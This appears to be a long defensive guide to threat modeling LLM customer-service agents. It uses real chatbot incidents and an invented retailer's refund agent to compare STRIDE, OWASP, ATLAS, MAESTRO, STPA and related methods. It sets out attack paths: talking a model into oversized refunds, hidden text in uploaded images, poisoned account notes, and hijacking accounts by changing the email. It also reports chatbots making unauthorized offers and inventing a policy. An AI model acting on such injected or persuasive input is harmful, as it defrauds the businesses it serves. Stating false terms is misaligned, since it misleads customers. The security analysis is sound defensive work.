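When a chatbot makes an offer, the customer may also claim to have a contract. Businesses have long had this problem with staff who exceed their authority. A representative has actual authority to do what the business has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the business has led a reasonable customer to believe is permitted. Apparent authority can bind the business even if the representative broke instructions.

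In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this rule to chatbots because companies give them official branding and a customer service role, and customers cannot tell which promises the company has authorized. If courts do, a prompt that forbids discounts would limit only the chatbot's actual authority. Hinojosa cites no court that has decided a chatbot case this way. A judge might hesitate to call software a representative, but could reach the same result by treating its words as the company's own, as the Hamm court did.

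Under the law of mistake, a customer who knew that an offer was an error generally cannot enforce it against the business. In many places, the same applies to a customer who should have known. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted their price per pound instead of per skin. A pound held about three skins, so the mistake cut the price to about a third of what they intended. The court refused to enforce the bargain because the buyer, who knew the trade, must have realized that the price was wrong. The details vary by country, but both rules depend heavily on what the customer could honestly and reasonably have believed.

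The $1 Chevrolet is an easy case under this test. In December 2023 Chris Bakke gave instructions to the chatbot of a dealership in Watsonville, California, and then bid a dollar for a Tahoe worth about $70,000. The chatbot accepted and called the offer legally binding, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reported that the dealership honored none of the chatbot's offers and took the chatbot down. Bakke would almost certainly have lost in court, because he had dictated the chatbot's answer and knew that nobody sells a new car for a dollar.

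A less famous conversation with the same chatbot should worry an analyst more. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser negotiated the price of a used Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300 and got extras that included a weekend at a resort. Fraser had posed as a manager and could hardly claim to have been misled. But a 7% discount is ordinary in haggling, so the dealership could not call the price an obvious mistake, and an honest buyer who was offered it would have a reasonable claim to it.

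The case of a small UK business falls in between. The only source is the owner's Reddit post from February 2026, so the customer's side is missing. As Hinojosa retells it, the customer spent an hour talking the chatbot into a discount and then into raising it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's system did not accept the code. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit.

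Hinojosa argues that customers can reasonably rely on an official channel, and the chatbot seemed to have the power to issue coupons. But the customer had spent an hour pushing for a discount that few shops would give, and the rejected code was a clear sign that something was wrong. The owner probably had the better case, though nobody tested it in court. The ordering system refused a discount that the business had not created, as a check outside the model should, but the owner still had to deal with a customer who had a written promise.

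### Paying without a ruling

The chatbot's price in the BMW Toronto case was much more believable. Zack Giacomelli asked the dealership whether it would buy back a 2021 X3, and a chatbot called Quinn offered $27,162.79. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, Giacomelli then asked for $28,000, and the chatbot called that reasonable and suggested an appointment that afternoon. Moments later an employee phoned to withdraw the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had confused the balance on Giacomelli's loan with the dealership's purchase price, an error of about $7,000. Carscoops reported that Giacomelli had not known Quinn was software.

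Apparent authority would have favored Giacomelli, because dealerships routinely buy cars. The dealership would have had difficulty proving mistake, because a seller may not know what a used car is worth to a dealer. But the dealership still may not have been bound. A business can usually withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it, and a counteroffer normally cancels the original offer. Giacomelli had made a counteroffer, and it is debatable whether the chatbot then accepted it.

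The dealership paid the original $27,162.79 anyway, after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. It now has people handle such deals, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). Its staff had caught the error within minutes, before Giacomelli had given up the car or turned down another buyer, but it still cost the dealership about $7,000.

Cursor, a programming tool, lost customers because its support chatbot made a false statement that nobody would have wanted to enforce. In April 2025, some users found that switching between computers logged them out. When one wrote to support, the chatbot replied that company policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. Users who relied on several machines announced online that they were canceling, and Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized publicly. Nobody outside the company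 knows how many left. Limits on the discounts a chatbot can offer would not have prevented this, because the false policy was a restriction.

### Listing what the model may state

Before launch, the analyst should list the prices, policies and deadlines that the model may state, where each must be copied from, and who can withdraw a wrong statement. Like refunds, these statements belong on the diagram of the process. For the retailer, a first version could look like this:

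| Statement | Copied from | Who can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The amount of a refund | The refund software, after it has approved the payment | Head of payments |
| The last day to return an order | The date that the order system calculates for that order | Returns manager |
| The rules on returns | The current approved text, word for word | Returns manager, with legal advice |
| A price or discount | The pricing system, including any coupon code | Sales manager |
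| An exception or extra compensation | A written decision by a member of staff | The manager of that employee |

Ordinary software should copy the date or amount from the source into the reply, because a model can misstate a correct source. Aesthetify said that its chatbot drew only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claim about the two doctors, but the chatbot still gave three false answers about them. Even when software inserts the correct date, the model could add that the deadline doesn't apply to this customer. Using a single source for the chatbot and the website also prevents the conflict that arose at Air Canada, where the two gave different rules.

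The person who can withdraw a chatbot's statement needs the power to correct the source, stop the chatbot from answering on that topic and contact everyone who received the same answer. A quick correction helps only if it reaches customers before they act. Moffatt booked the first flight on the day of the chat, so Air Canada would have had to notice the error within hours. Once a customer has acted, the company has to decide whether to honor the statement, and for small sums it usually should. If the retailer's model gave a wrong deadline in one of every 200 refund conversations, about 50 customers a month would be affected, and honoring their claims would cost roughly $3,000 a month at an average of $60 each.

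The retailer also needs its own record of each conversation. Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot, and an airline employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. A customer can forge a screenshot in a few minutes, and without a record the retailer could not tell it from a real one.

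## Drawing the process: decisions, permissions and sources of influence

For a process with a language model, a useful answer to "What are we working on?" has to show more than which programs are connected. At the invented retailer, it should show who could get a $900 refund out of the system and what would stop them. Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it truly operates, not the simplified version in design documents. An analyst can do this in seven steps:

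1. Follow one case from request to payment.
2. Mark every decision point, meaning every step whose result changes who gets money, goods, access or a promise.
3. Record who benefits from each outcome.
4. List the model's permissions, down to the data field.
5. List every text, image or record that can influence the model, and who can write to it.
6. Mark what the process proves about identity, and where.
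7. Mark every later step that accepts the model's output without checking it.

### One refund, from request to payment

A customer writes that an $80 mixer arrived cracked and uploads a photograph. A program called the prompt builder combines the message and photograph with the refund policy, the order, the courier's delivery record and notes from the customer's earlier chats. The model reads the result and calls the refund function. The refund software pays, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. For a claim above $100, the model is supposed to write a summary for a clerk, who decides. Suppose the retailer has mistakenly put the $100 limit only in the model's instructions and allowed the refund software to pay any card the model names.

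A real case from the logs works better than a typical one described from memory, because people tend to forget small steps, such as the note the model leaves on the account afterwards.

The model makes six decisions: whether to pay, how much, to which card, whether the customer must return the mixer, whether a clerk sees the case, and what the reply promises. The decision about the clerk is easy to miss. Managers would probably describe the process as "staff approve everything above $100", but staff see a large claim only if the model follows its instructions and passes it on.

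Recording who benefits helps identify the likely attackers. A dishonest customer gains from an undeserved refund. The power to choose which card receives the money is mainly useful to a thief who has got into someone else's account, since honest customers rarely care which card is used. The courier avoids a claim if the model records the damage as a manufacturing fault. A wrong refusal benefits the retailer, at least in the short run, so the retailer's staff have little reason to look for it.

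### Permissions, sources and proof

The analyst should list the model's permissions from the functions' definitions and access rights, because the prompt describes only what the model is supposed to do. The retailer's refund function has five fields: order number, amount, card, reason, and whether to waive the return. The model fills in all five, although the order number could come from the customer's login and the card from the original payment. The function for customer records is meant for correcting delivery addresses, but it can change any field, including the email address that receives password resets. Tenable's travel agent had the same fault, which let it change the price field.

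*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which analyzes agent code, explains that a parameter a model can set through a tool has different security implications from an internal one, even if both end up in the same low-level operation. For example, the bank may receive an $80 refund in the same format whether the order system calculated the amount or the model chose it, but a customer can persuade only the model to increase it.

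*Beyond Predefined Sinks* lists user instructions, retrieved documents, web content, memory, model outputs and external tools as places where untrusted information may originate. Memory is easy to misjudge because it can look like an internal record. The retailer's account notes are in its own database, but the model wrote many of them from what customers told it. If a customer claims that a supervisor approved a refund, the model may record the approval as fact, and the notes will then appear to confirm the claim the next time the customer makes contact.

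The analyst should also note what each identity check proves. Suppose customers either log in with a password or, as guests, give an order number and postal code. The password proves that the person knows it. The order number and postal code are both on the parcel, so they prove only that the person has seen the parcel, as a neighbor or courier might have. That may be enough for reading out a delivery date, but not for changing an email address. Neither method proves a customer's claim that a mixer is broken. A name typed into the chat proves nothing, so the analyst should not mark it as a check.

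Several later steps rely on the model's output. The refund software accepts the amount and the card, the next chat accepts the account notes, and a busy clerk may accept the summary without opening the photograph. The finance department may count refunds by the reason the model entered. A customer who deceives the model would then also distort the figures the retailer uses to look for fraud.

### The refund desk as a data flow diagram

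An analyst can draw these findings as a data flow diagram or write the same diagram as a list of flows, each with a start, an end and the data it carries. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, specified their diagrams this way so that software could examine them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, adds useful details for each trust boundary: the attacker-controlled data that crosses it, the privileged operation that follows, and the component in between. For the refund desk, the result looks like this:

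| Flow across a boundary | What an attacker may control | What can follow | What checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer to prompt builder | Messages, photograph, receipt | The model believes a false claim | File type and size only |
| Courier to order records | Delivery record | The model treats a false record as fact | The courier's login |
| Prompt builder to model | All of the above, in one prompt with the refund policy | The model chooses an action | Nothing |
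| Model to refund software | Order number, amount, card, reason, waiver of the return | A payment, and goods that the customer keeps | The order number must exist |
| Model to customer records | Email address, account notes | A stolen account, or a false note that later chats read | Nothing |
| Model to clerk | Summary of a large claim | Approval of a large refund | The clerk, if they look at the evidence |
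| Model to customer | The reply | A promise | Nothing |

If a team draws the prompt builder, the model and the refund software as one box labeled "AI", the diagram won't show the flows between them or have a place to mark the missing check on the card. A single box would also have hidden the cause Meta gave for the Instagram thefts, which was software separate from the support tool. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots controlled through language models, instead draws separate processes for coordinating the system, building prompts and managing the exchange with the model. It places the model, which another company hosts, outside the trust boundary.

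Where analysts draw trust boundaries also determines what they examine. For a healthcare assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) defined eight trust boundaries, treated the flows across them as potential attack paths and assumed that flows within each boundary were secure. That assumption saves work, but if the retailer's analyst put the model and the refund software inside the same boundary, nobody would examine the request that triggers a refund.

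Another common error is to draw the model's instructions as a trust boundary, for example as a dashed line labeled "refunds up to $100 only" after the model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* suggests a stricter meaning, in which a boundary exists because some control separates the parties. An instruction isn't such a control, because the model can fail to follow it.

The same goes for labels around the untrusted text. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot that read customers' emails, using 50 attack prompts three times each. When they removed markup from the emails, enclosed them in labels and strengthened the instructions, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The chatbot used Llama 3 8B, a small, old model, and a newer one might do better. But a control that fails about one time in seven is not a boundary. An analyst can test any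 such boundary line by imagining that the model ignores the instruction. If nothing else would stop the $900 refund, the line doesn't belong in the diagram.

Microsoft calls prompt assembly a security boundary. This makes sense for the software that selects what goes into the prompt, since it can leave out other customers' orders, but not for the text inside the prompt.

Teams that ask a language model to draw the diagram should check it for the same errors. Shostack recalls that soon after his class had discussed why trust boundaries matter, a student called such a diagram "pretty good" even though it had none.

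### When to add a business process diagram

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) can show the order of events, which a data flow diagram does not. For example, it can show that a clerk must approve a refund before the money leaves. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes this flowchart-like notation. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) is intended for the people who design and manage a process and those who turn it into software.

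*Threat Identification and Mitigation using Process Models* (Sager and Hochuli, 2025) explains the main symbols. A pool represents an organization, and the lanes inside it represent the people or systems involved. Activities are the steps, and gateways are the points where the path divides or joins. Arrows called sequence flows connect the steps within a pool, while message flows run between pools. For the refund desk, the customer has one pool and the retailer has another, with lanes for the agent, the clerk and the payments department. A gateway routes claims over $100 to the clerk before payment.

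That diagram would show the retailer's policy correctly, but not that the model can pay $900 without the clerk. The data flow diagram shows the direct path from the model to the refund software, but not the rule that the path violates. An analyst who compares the two diagrams can see the contradiction. BPMN can also attach documents and data to a step, but its standard symbols don't record who could have altered that material or how far to trust it.

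Sager and Hochuli argue that threat modeling usually focuses on technical vulnerabilities and often overlooks weaknesses in process design. There is little evidence that BPMN corrects this. Their tool looks for insider threats, and two security experts evaluated it.

BPMN is still worth using where several people handle a case, especially if the company already has a diagram. Support and finance staff can correct the diagram and help mark the decision points. The analyst can then draw a data flow diagram of the part around the model. A chatbot that only answers questions needs just the data flow diagram. If a model has no functions to call and only drafts recommendations for a clerk, a BPMN diagram and a list of sources may be enough. The refund desk needs both diagrams because the model pays some claims itself and prepares others for staff. It needs only a few of the symbols in ISO/IEC's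 *Information technology — Object Management Group Business Process Model and Notation* (2013), the 507-page international version of the standard.

### Whether language models need new symbols

Shostack says that data flow diagrams don't need to be extended for language models. An analyst can draw the model with the existing shapes and then ask what it decides and what it controls.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for methods that explicitly capture where a model's flawed output may spread, who is responsible for validating or acting on it, and where people's reliance on it becomes dangerous. They also want symbols for outside components such as third-party software libraries.

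Some of the criticism is older than today's agents. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) objected in *Security Threat Modeling* that data flow diagrams do not distinguish data that a program treats as code from other data. They had SQL injection in mind, but the objection applies even better to a prompt. They also found that analysts use trust boundaries to mean different things, including a change in privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, and a group of machines on the same network.

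*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the most elaborate extension, a tool called ThreatFinderAI that adds 72 symbols for AI-related parts to the usual shapes. Each symbol has a machine-readable description, which the tool uses to look up known threats to whatever the analyst has drawn.

In the plain diagram of the refund desk, the model is a process, two arrows carry the photograph and the policy into the prompt builder, and another carries the summary to the clerk. The diagram includes every path in the table above, but the arrow to the clerk looks the same whether the clerk examines the photograph or approves whatever the summary recommends.

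The extended version gives the prompt its own symbol to mark where trusted and untrusted text mix. It also labels each of the four arrows leaving the model with the name of whoever checks it, and two of the labels read "nobody". This version adds no paths to the plain one, but it makes the missing checks much harder to overlook. A written note on an ordinary arrow would do the same, as the last column of the table does. The new information seems more valuable than the new shapes, but because the flaws were already known, this comparison can't show which version would help a team discover them.

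As a compromise, Faily and colleagues, who include Shostack, leave the diagram unchanged and keep the additional information in separate models of people's tasks and the system's goals. They found questionable flows this way in a small pilot based on a water company's software updates. They acknowledge that small teams may not be able to maintain so many models, but most could maintain a table. *ASTRIDE* (2025) also works from existing kinds of diagrams and adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE.

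The experimental evidence does not settle the dispute. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They found that ThreatFinderAI had the broadest coverage and attributed this partly to its notation. However, the tool also came with its own threat databases, and a method with more ordinary diagrams covered the same four of ten categories on a widely used list of risks. None of the three methods covered the category of excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. That fault in the refund function is the retailer's most serious problem, and on this evidence new symbols do not help much with it.

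Two experiments tested data flow diagrams on students. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024), 24 students answered questions about the security of two programs. They averaged 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without one. Every diagram had notes on features such as encryption, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students tried to separate real threats from made-up ones. When the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows messages in order, the data flow diagram made no significant difference. Neither experiment compared ordinary symbols with AI-specific ones.

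For now, the retailer should keep the four ordinary shapes and write on each arrow who can alter the data and what checks it. Its support and finance staff can learn those shapes in a few minutes but would probably not learn 72 more.

### Pairing each source with each action

Source-sink analysis uses the finished map to list possible attacks. OpenAI defines a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, so the analyst pairs every source with every action and asks what could go wrong. Here are five sources and four actions from the refund desk:

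| Source and who can write to it | Pay a refund | Waive the return | Change the email address | Summarize a claim for a clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages (anyone in the chat) | False report of damage | Customer claims to have thrown the item away | Thief poses as the owner | Customer's story appears as fact |
| Photograph or receipt (the customer, or whoever made the file) | Generated picture of a crack | Edited picture makes the item look unsafe to ship | Hidden text requests a new address | Hidden text dictates the wording |
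| Account notes (staff, and customers through earlier chats) | Old note claims that a supervisor approved | Old note claims that no return is needed | Old note claims that the owner confirmed a new address | Customer's old claim looks like a staff finding |
| Delivery record (the courier's staff) | False record of damage | Parcel falsely listed as lost | Comment field contains an instruction | False record supports the claim |
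| Refund policy (employees who can edit it) | Unauthorized increase in the limit | Unauthorized exception | Weakened identity rule | Clerk sees the wrong rule |

Conventional software tools can often trace data from a source to a sink by following values through a program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this method does not transfer directly to agents, because a model may rewrite or summarize untrusted text, or use it to choose a later action. In the call that refunds the mixer, the order number, amount and card may all match the retailer's records. None of these values came from the false story about the crack, but the model would not have made the call without the story.

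The cautious solution is to assume that everything in the prompt can influence everything the model does. *Sightline* (2026), which studies how data passes through calls to language models, notes that this assumption never misses a connection but also marks many that do not exist. A method that removes some of the pairs may remove a real one, so *Sightline* requires any such method to state how often it does so. The retailer can avoid this problem by having a person review all 20 pairs, which can be done in an afternoon. The agent in TACT-Bench's test shop has 33 functions, so the same five sources would produce 165 pairs. Analysts there might reasonably start with the functions that move money or change accounts.

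A pair in the table can cover both fraud and ordinary business. Honest customers also use messages and photographs to obtain refunds, so the retailer can't simply block those pairs. The retailer has more control over the columns than the rows. If the model could no longer change email addresses, all five attacks in that column would disappear. But the retailer couldn't remove the row for messages without closing the chat.

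## What the established threat modeling frameworks ask

The 20 pairs of sources and actions show where an attacker could reach the refund desk, but somebody still has to think of the attacks. Threat modeling frameworks help by giving the analyst questions to ask. They differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a part of the diagram, an attacker's goal, a list of known weaknesses or a loss the business wants to avoid. The starting point affects what the analyst finds. Someone who works from a list of attacks on language models will quickly think of prompt injection, but may never ask why the refund software pays any card in the model's output.

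### STRIDE, attack trees and PASTA

Analysts who apply STRIDE to each element of a diagram check processes for all six threat types, data flows and data stores for only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties for only spoofing and repudiation. The refund desk has three outside parties (the customer, the courier and the clerk), three processes (the prompt builder, the model and the refund software), three data stores (order records, customer records and the refund policy) and seven flows across trust boundaries. That makes 54 checks, most of which take a few seconds. One of the more useful checks, for elevation of privilege at the refund software, is whether a customer can get more money through the model than the refund policy allows. At the retailer a customer can, because only the model's instructions contain the $100 limit.

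STRIDE is less helpful with a real customer who lies. Someone who logs in with their own password and falsely claims that their mixer is cracked has not spoofed an identity, tampered with data or gained new privileges. Repudiation comes closest, but it covers denying something that happened, and this customer is making something up. Even for ordinary software, a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found STRIDE rather slow and prone to overlooking threats.

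The security firm Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents, because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside party at once. This problem matters much less if the analyst draws the prompt builder, the model and the account notes separately, since each part then gets its own checks.

With an attack tree, the analyst starts from what the attacker wants. The goal goes at the top, and below it the analyst writes the different ways to reach it and the steps each one requires. If the analyst estimates what each step costs the attacker, the cost of a path is the sum of its steps, and the cost of the goal is that of the cheapest path. Here is a small tree for getting $900 for undamaged goods, written as a table with invented times:

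| Path | Steps | Attacker's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the model | Place any order (5 minutes), talk the model into a $900 refund (15) | 20 minutes |
| Through the clerk | Order a $900 item (5), generate a picture of damage (10), write a claim that the model summarizes favorably (20) | 35 minutes |
| Through someone else's account | Find a discarded parcel label (120), get the model to change the email address (30), reset the password and make a claim (10) | 160 minutes |

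Using the tree, the analyst asks what the attacker would do if the retailer closed the quickest path. Enforcing the $100 limit in the refund software would stop the model from paying $900, but going through the clerk takes only 15 minutes longer, so the retailer would also need its clerks to open the photographs. The main weakness of attack trees is that the analyst has to think of the paths and can't tell from the finished tree whether one is missing.

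PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a longer procedure that Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana set out in a 2015 book. In seven stages, the team defines its business objectives, sets the technical scope, breaks the application into parts, analyzes threats, looks for weaknesses, models attacks and estimates the risk to the business. It can use STRIDE and attack trees in this work. Seven stages are a lot for one chatbot, but starting from business objectives leads the team to ask how much fraud at the refund desk would cancel out the savings from using a model, a question that STRIDE and attack trees wouldn't raise. Only the finance department can answer it, so PASTA involves finance early.

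### PHANTOM-B and the OWASP lists

Shostack released version 1.0 of PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for the parts of a system that use a language model. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. The analyst considers all eight for each model in the diagram and uses STRIDE for the whole system. Shostack intends the letters to help a team find threats, so the team doesn't need to agree on which letter a threat belongs to.

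For the refund desk, asking what the model decides and controls quickly points to the card field in the refund function. Non-explainability raises the issue of whether the retailer could explain a refusal to a customer who disputes it, an issue most security lists leave out. Shostack warns against asking the model for the explanation, because it will produce a plausible answer instead of an accurate analysis of what it did.

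PHANTOM-B deliberately omits defenses, as well as threats that matter only to companies that train models. Shostack, who designed it, rates the effort to learn and use it as low. He rates MITRE ATLAS as high on both and MAESTRO as "very high" to learn, partly because MAESTRO doesn't follow his own four questions. His ratings may be biased toward his own framework, but PHANTOM-B's eight prompts probably do take less time to learn than ATLAS's catalog of more than a hundred techniques.

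The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes two relevant lists of ten risks. OWASP (2026) released the current list for language model applications on August 3. In order, its entries are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up the operator's costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in how a system stores and searches documents), and improper output handling (software that acts on the model's output without checking it).

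Experts vote on the ranking, but for the 2026 edition OWASP also compared their votes with recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, could classify 6,639 of them, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. The experts put prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

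Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that fewer successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent prompt injection. That may be true, but the databases record software flaws, and a retailer that pays a false claim has no reason to report a flaw. The incident count is therefore a poor measure of how often customers deceive refund agents.

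Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and it is the most useful entry for the refund desk. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, divides the problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An analyst can turn each into a question. Does the model need a function for changing customer records? If it does, why can that function change the email address as well as the delivery address? Why can the model pay $900 before a clerk has approved it?

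Two lower entries, misinformation and hidden context exposure, also apply. Infosecurity Magazine describes OWASP's misinformation entry as false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. This includes a wrong promise to a customer and a wrong approval that nobody tricked the model into giving. Hidden context exposure concerns instructions that users are not supposed to see, and the retailer's $100 limit is enforced only by such an instruction. OWASP advises that these instructions should never be the only control on what a user may do, according to an SC Media article produced with the project.

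The OWASP list has no separate entry for persuasion. It defines prompt injection broadly, as input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, so it is unclear whether a false story about a broken plate counts. An analyst who uses the list should add an entry for lies that contain no instructions.

OWASP's other list, from December 2025, covers agents, or systems in which the model acts, while the list for language model applications treats the model as one component of a program. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. The entry on trust concerns polished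 explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. For the refund desk, the question is whether a clerk would notice if the model's confident summary of a $900 claim left out the delivery record. The entries on code execution and communication between agents don't apply, because the retailer's model can't run code or communicate with other agents.

### MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO

ATLAS is a catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalog of ordinary cyberattacks. Both list tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. A recent release of the ATLAS data is version 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026). The training company EC-Council counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures in ATLAS.

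A small team won't discuss all 170 ATLAS techniques, but it can shorten the list by level of evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, describes a filter for these levels. A retailer could start with the realized techniques, though the label doesn't show how often attackers use them.

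ATLAS includes poisoning an agent's memory as a technique, which leads the analyst to ask whether a customer could use today's chat to plant an account note that helps with next month's claim. But ATLAS does not show where in a particular system to look, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz list the lack of assessment steps as its main limitation. A team needs a diagram of the system before it can tell which techniques matter.

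MAESTRO gives the analyst more structure. Huang (2025) proposed it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* as a way to examine an agent layer by layer. IriusRisk, a threat modeling company, lists the original seven layers as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation and observability. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a version 2.0 with ten layers in three domains, plus governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that apply across them.

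After examining each layer, the analyst looks for threats that cross from one to another. At the refund desk, the analyst might ask whether a false account note in the data layer could lead the agent to make a payment without the monitoring layer recording where the note came from. The question is useful, but the analyst could reach much the same one from the table of sources and actions with less preparation. A retailer that rents its model and servers also controls only some of the layers. MAESTRO makes more sense for a company that runs many agents and much of the technology underneath them.

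### ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI

*ASTRIDE* adds a seventh category to STRIDE, AI agent-specific attacks, which includes prompt injection, misuse of an agent's memory and unsafe tool calls. For the refund desk, a team can use this category to ask what could make the model call the refund function when no refund is due. The cause could be persuasion or an unprovoked error, so the category is useful even to a team that never installs the software.

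The software is meant to automate the analysis. Three image-reading models examine the diagram separately, and a fourth model combines their findings into one list of threats. The developers trained the image models on about two-thirds of roughly 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats already marked, and kept the rest for validation and testing. Good results on such data show mainly that the models have learned what counts as a threat in the generated diagrams, and are weaker evidence that the tool would notice an unchecked card field in a diagram drawn by a retailer.

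STRIDE-AI redefines STRIDE's six threat categories for AI systems. In the version by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, spoofing means impersonating a model, and tampering means poisoning its data or the model itself. Repudiation means losing the records of where an output came from, and information disclosure means extracting memorized training data. Denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means getting past the model's safety training. The analyst looks for these threats at each trust boundary, builds attack trees, and chooses fixes by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5.

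The new version of repudiation suits the refund desk because it covers whether the retailer could trace a disputed refund to the exact messages and documents in the prompt. The other changes leave some threats without an obvious category. One is an edited receipt, which is tampering in the ordinary sense. Another is refund software that pays $900 on request, since nobody has to get past the model's safety training for that to happen. The new meanings are better as additions to the old ones than as replacements.

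The main evidence for STRIDE-AI is the test of the email-reading chatbot, in which the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz made 30 attempts with each of five kinds of attack. The success rate fell from 90% to 20% for instructions split across an email and from 75% to 10% for instructions in retrieved documents. (The figures are presumably rounded, since 75% of 30 is not a whole number.) The risk score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

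These results measure the fixes much more than the framework. A competent tester could have chosen the same fixes without STRIDE-AI, and the study didn't compare it with another method. An attack counted as successful if the model left its intended scope, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content, so the test didn't measure whether someone could get a refund by telling a believable lie. The medium score may also understate the risk. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

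An unrelated method from 2021 is also called STRIDE-AI. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani designed it around the assets involved in building a model, from data collection through training to deployment. The analyst lists how each asset could fail and identifies the threats that could cause each failure. The method is of little use to a retailer that rents a finished model.

### Misuse cases, STPA and fraud risk assessment

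Software designers often describe a program through use cases, short accounts of what a user does and gets. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl introduced misuse cases around 2000 to describe what a hostile user would do with the same functions. The analyst draws both kinds in one diagram and marks which misuse cases threaten which use cases. At the refund desk, one use case is a customer getting a refund for a broken plate without returning the pieces. To find the matching misuse case, the analyst asks who would profit from learning that the model rarely requires customers to return cheap items. Support staff can answer this without security training, and they have probably dealt with some of these customers.

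STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems such as aircraft. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. It then considers four ways in which each control action could cause a loss:

| How the action could cause a loss | At the refund desk |
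| --- | --- |
| The controller does not take it when needed | The model does not pass a $900 claim to a clerk |
| The controller takes it when it should not | The model pays for a mixer that works |
| The timing or order is wrong | The model pays before the returned item arrives |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A monthly credit continues after the dispute is over |

For each unsafe action, the analyst asks what could lead the controller to take it. A common answer is that the controller has a false picture of the situation and gets no feedback that would correct it. For the refund desk, the analyst would ask how anyone would find out that a refund had been wrong. If the warehouse inspects returned mixers but nobody compares the results with the model's decisions, the model could approve false claims for months without anyone noticing.

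STPA does not need an attacker, so it also covers errors that nobody provoked and customers who were wrongly refused, provided the team includes those among its losses. It can take a lot of work, because a system with many actions and controllers produces a very long table.

Auditors and finance departments use fraud risk assessment. The team lists possible frauds, rates how likely and how costly each would be, matches them with existing controls, and judges what risk remains. The best-known guide, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies, had its second edition in 2023. The assessment covers employees as well as customers, so the team would ask whether someone who can edit the refund policy could increase the limit on Friday evening, have a friend make a claim, and restore the limit before Monday. Most AI-specific lists focus on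 outsiders, so a team using only those lists could easily miss this fraud.

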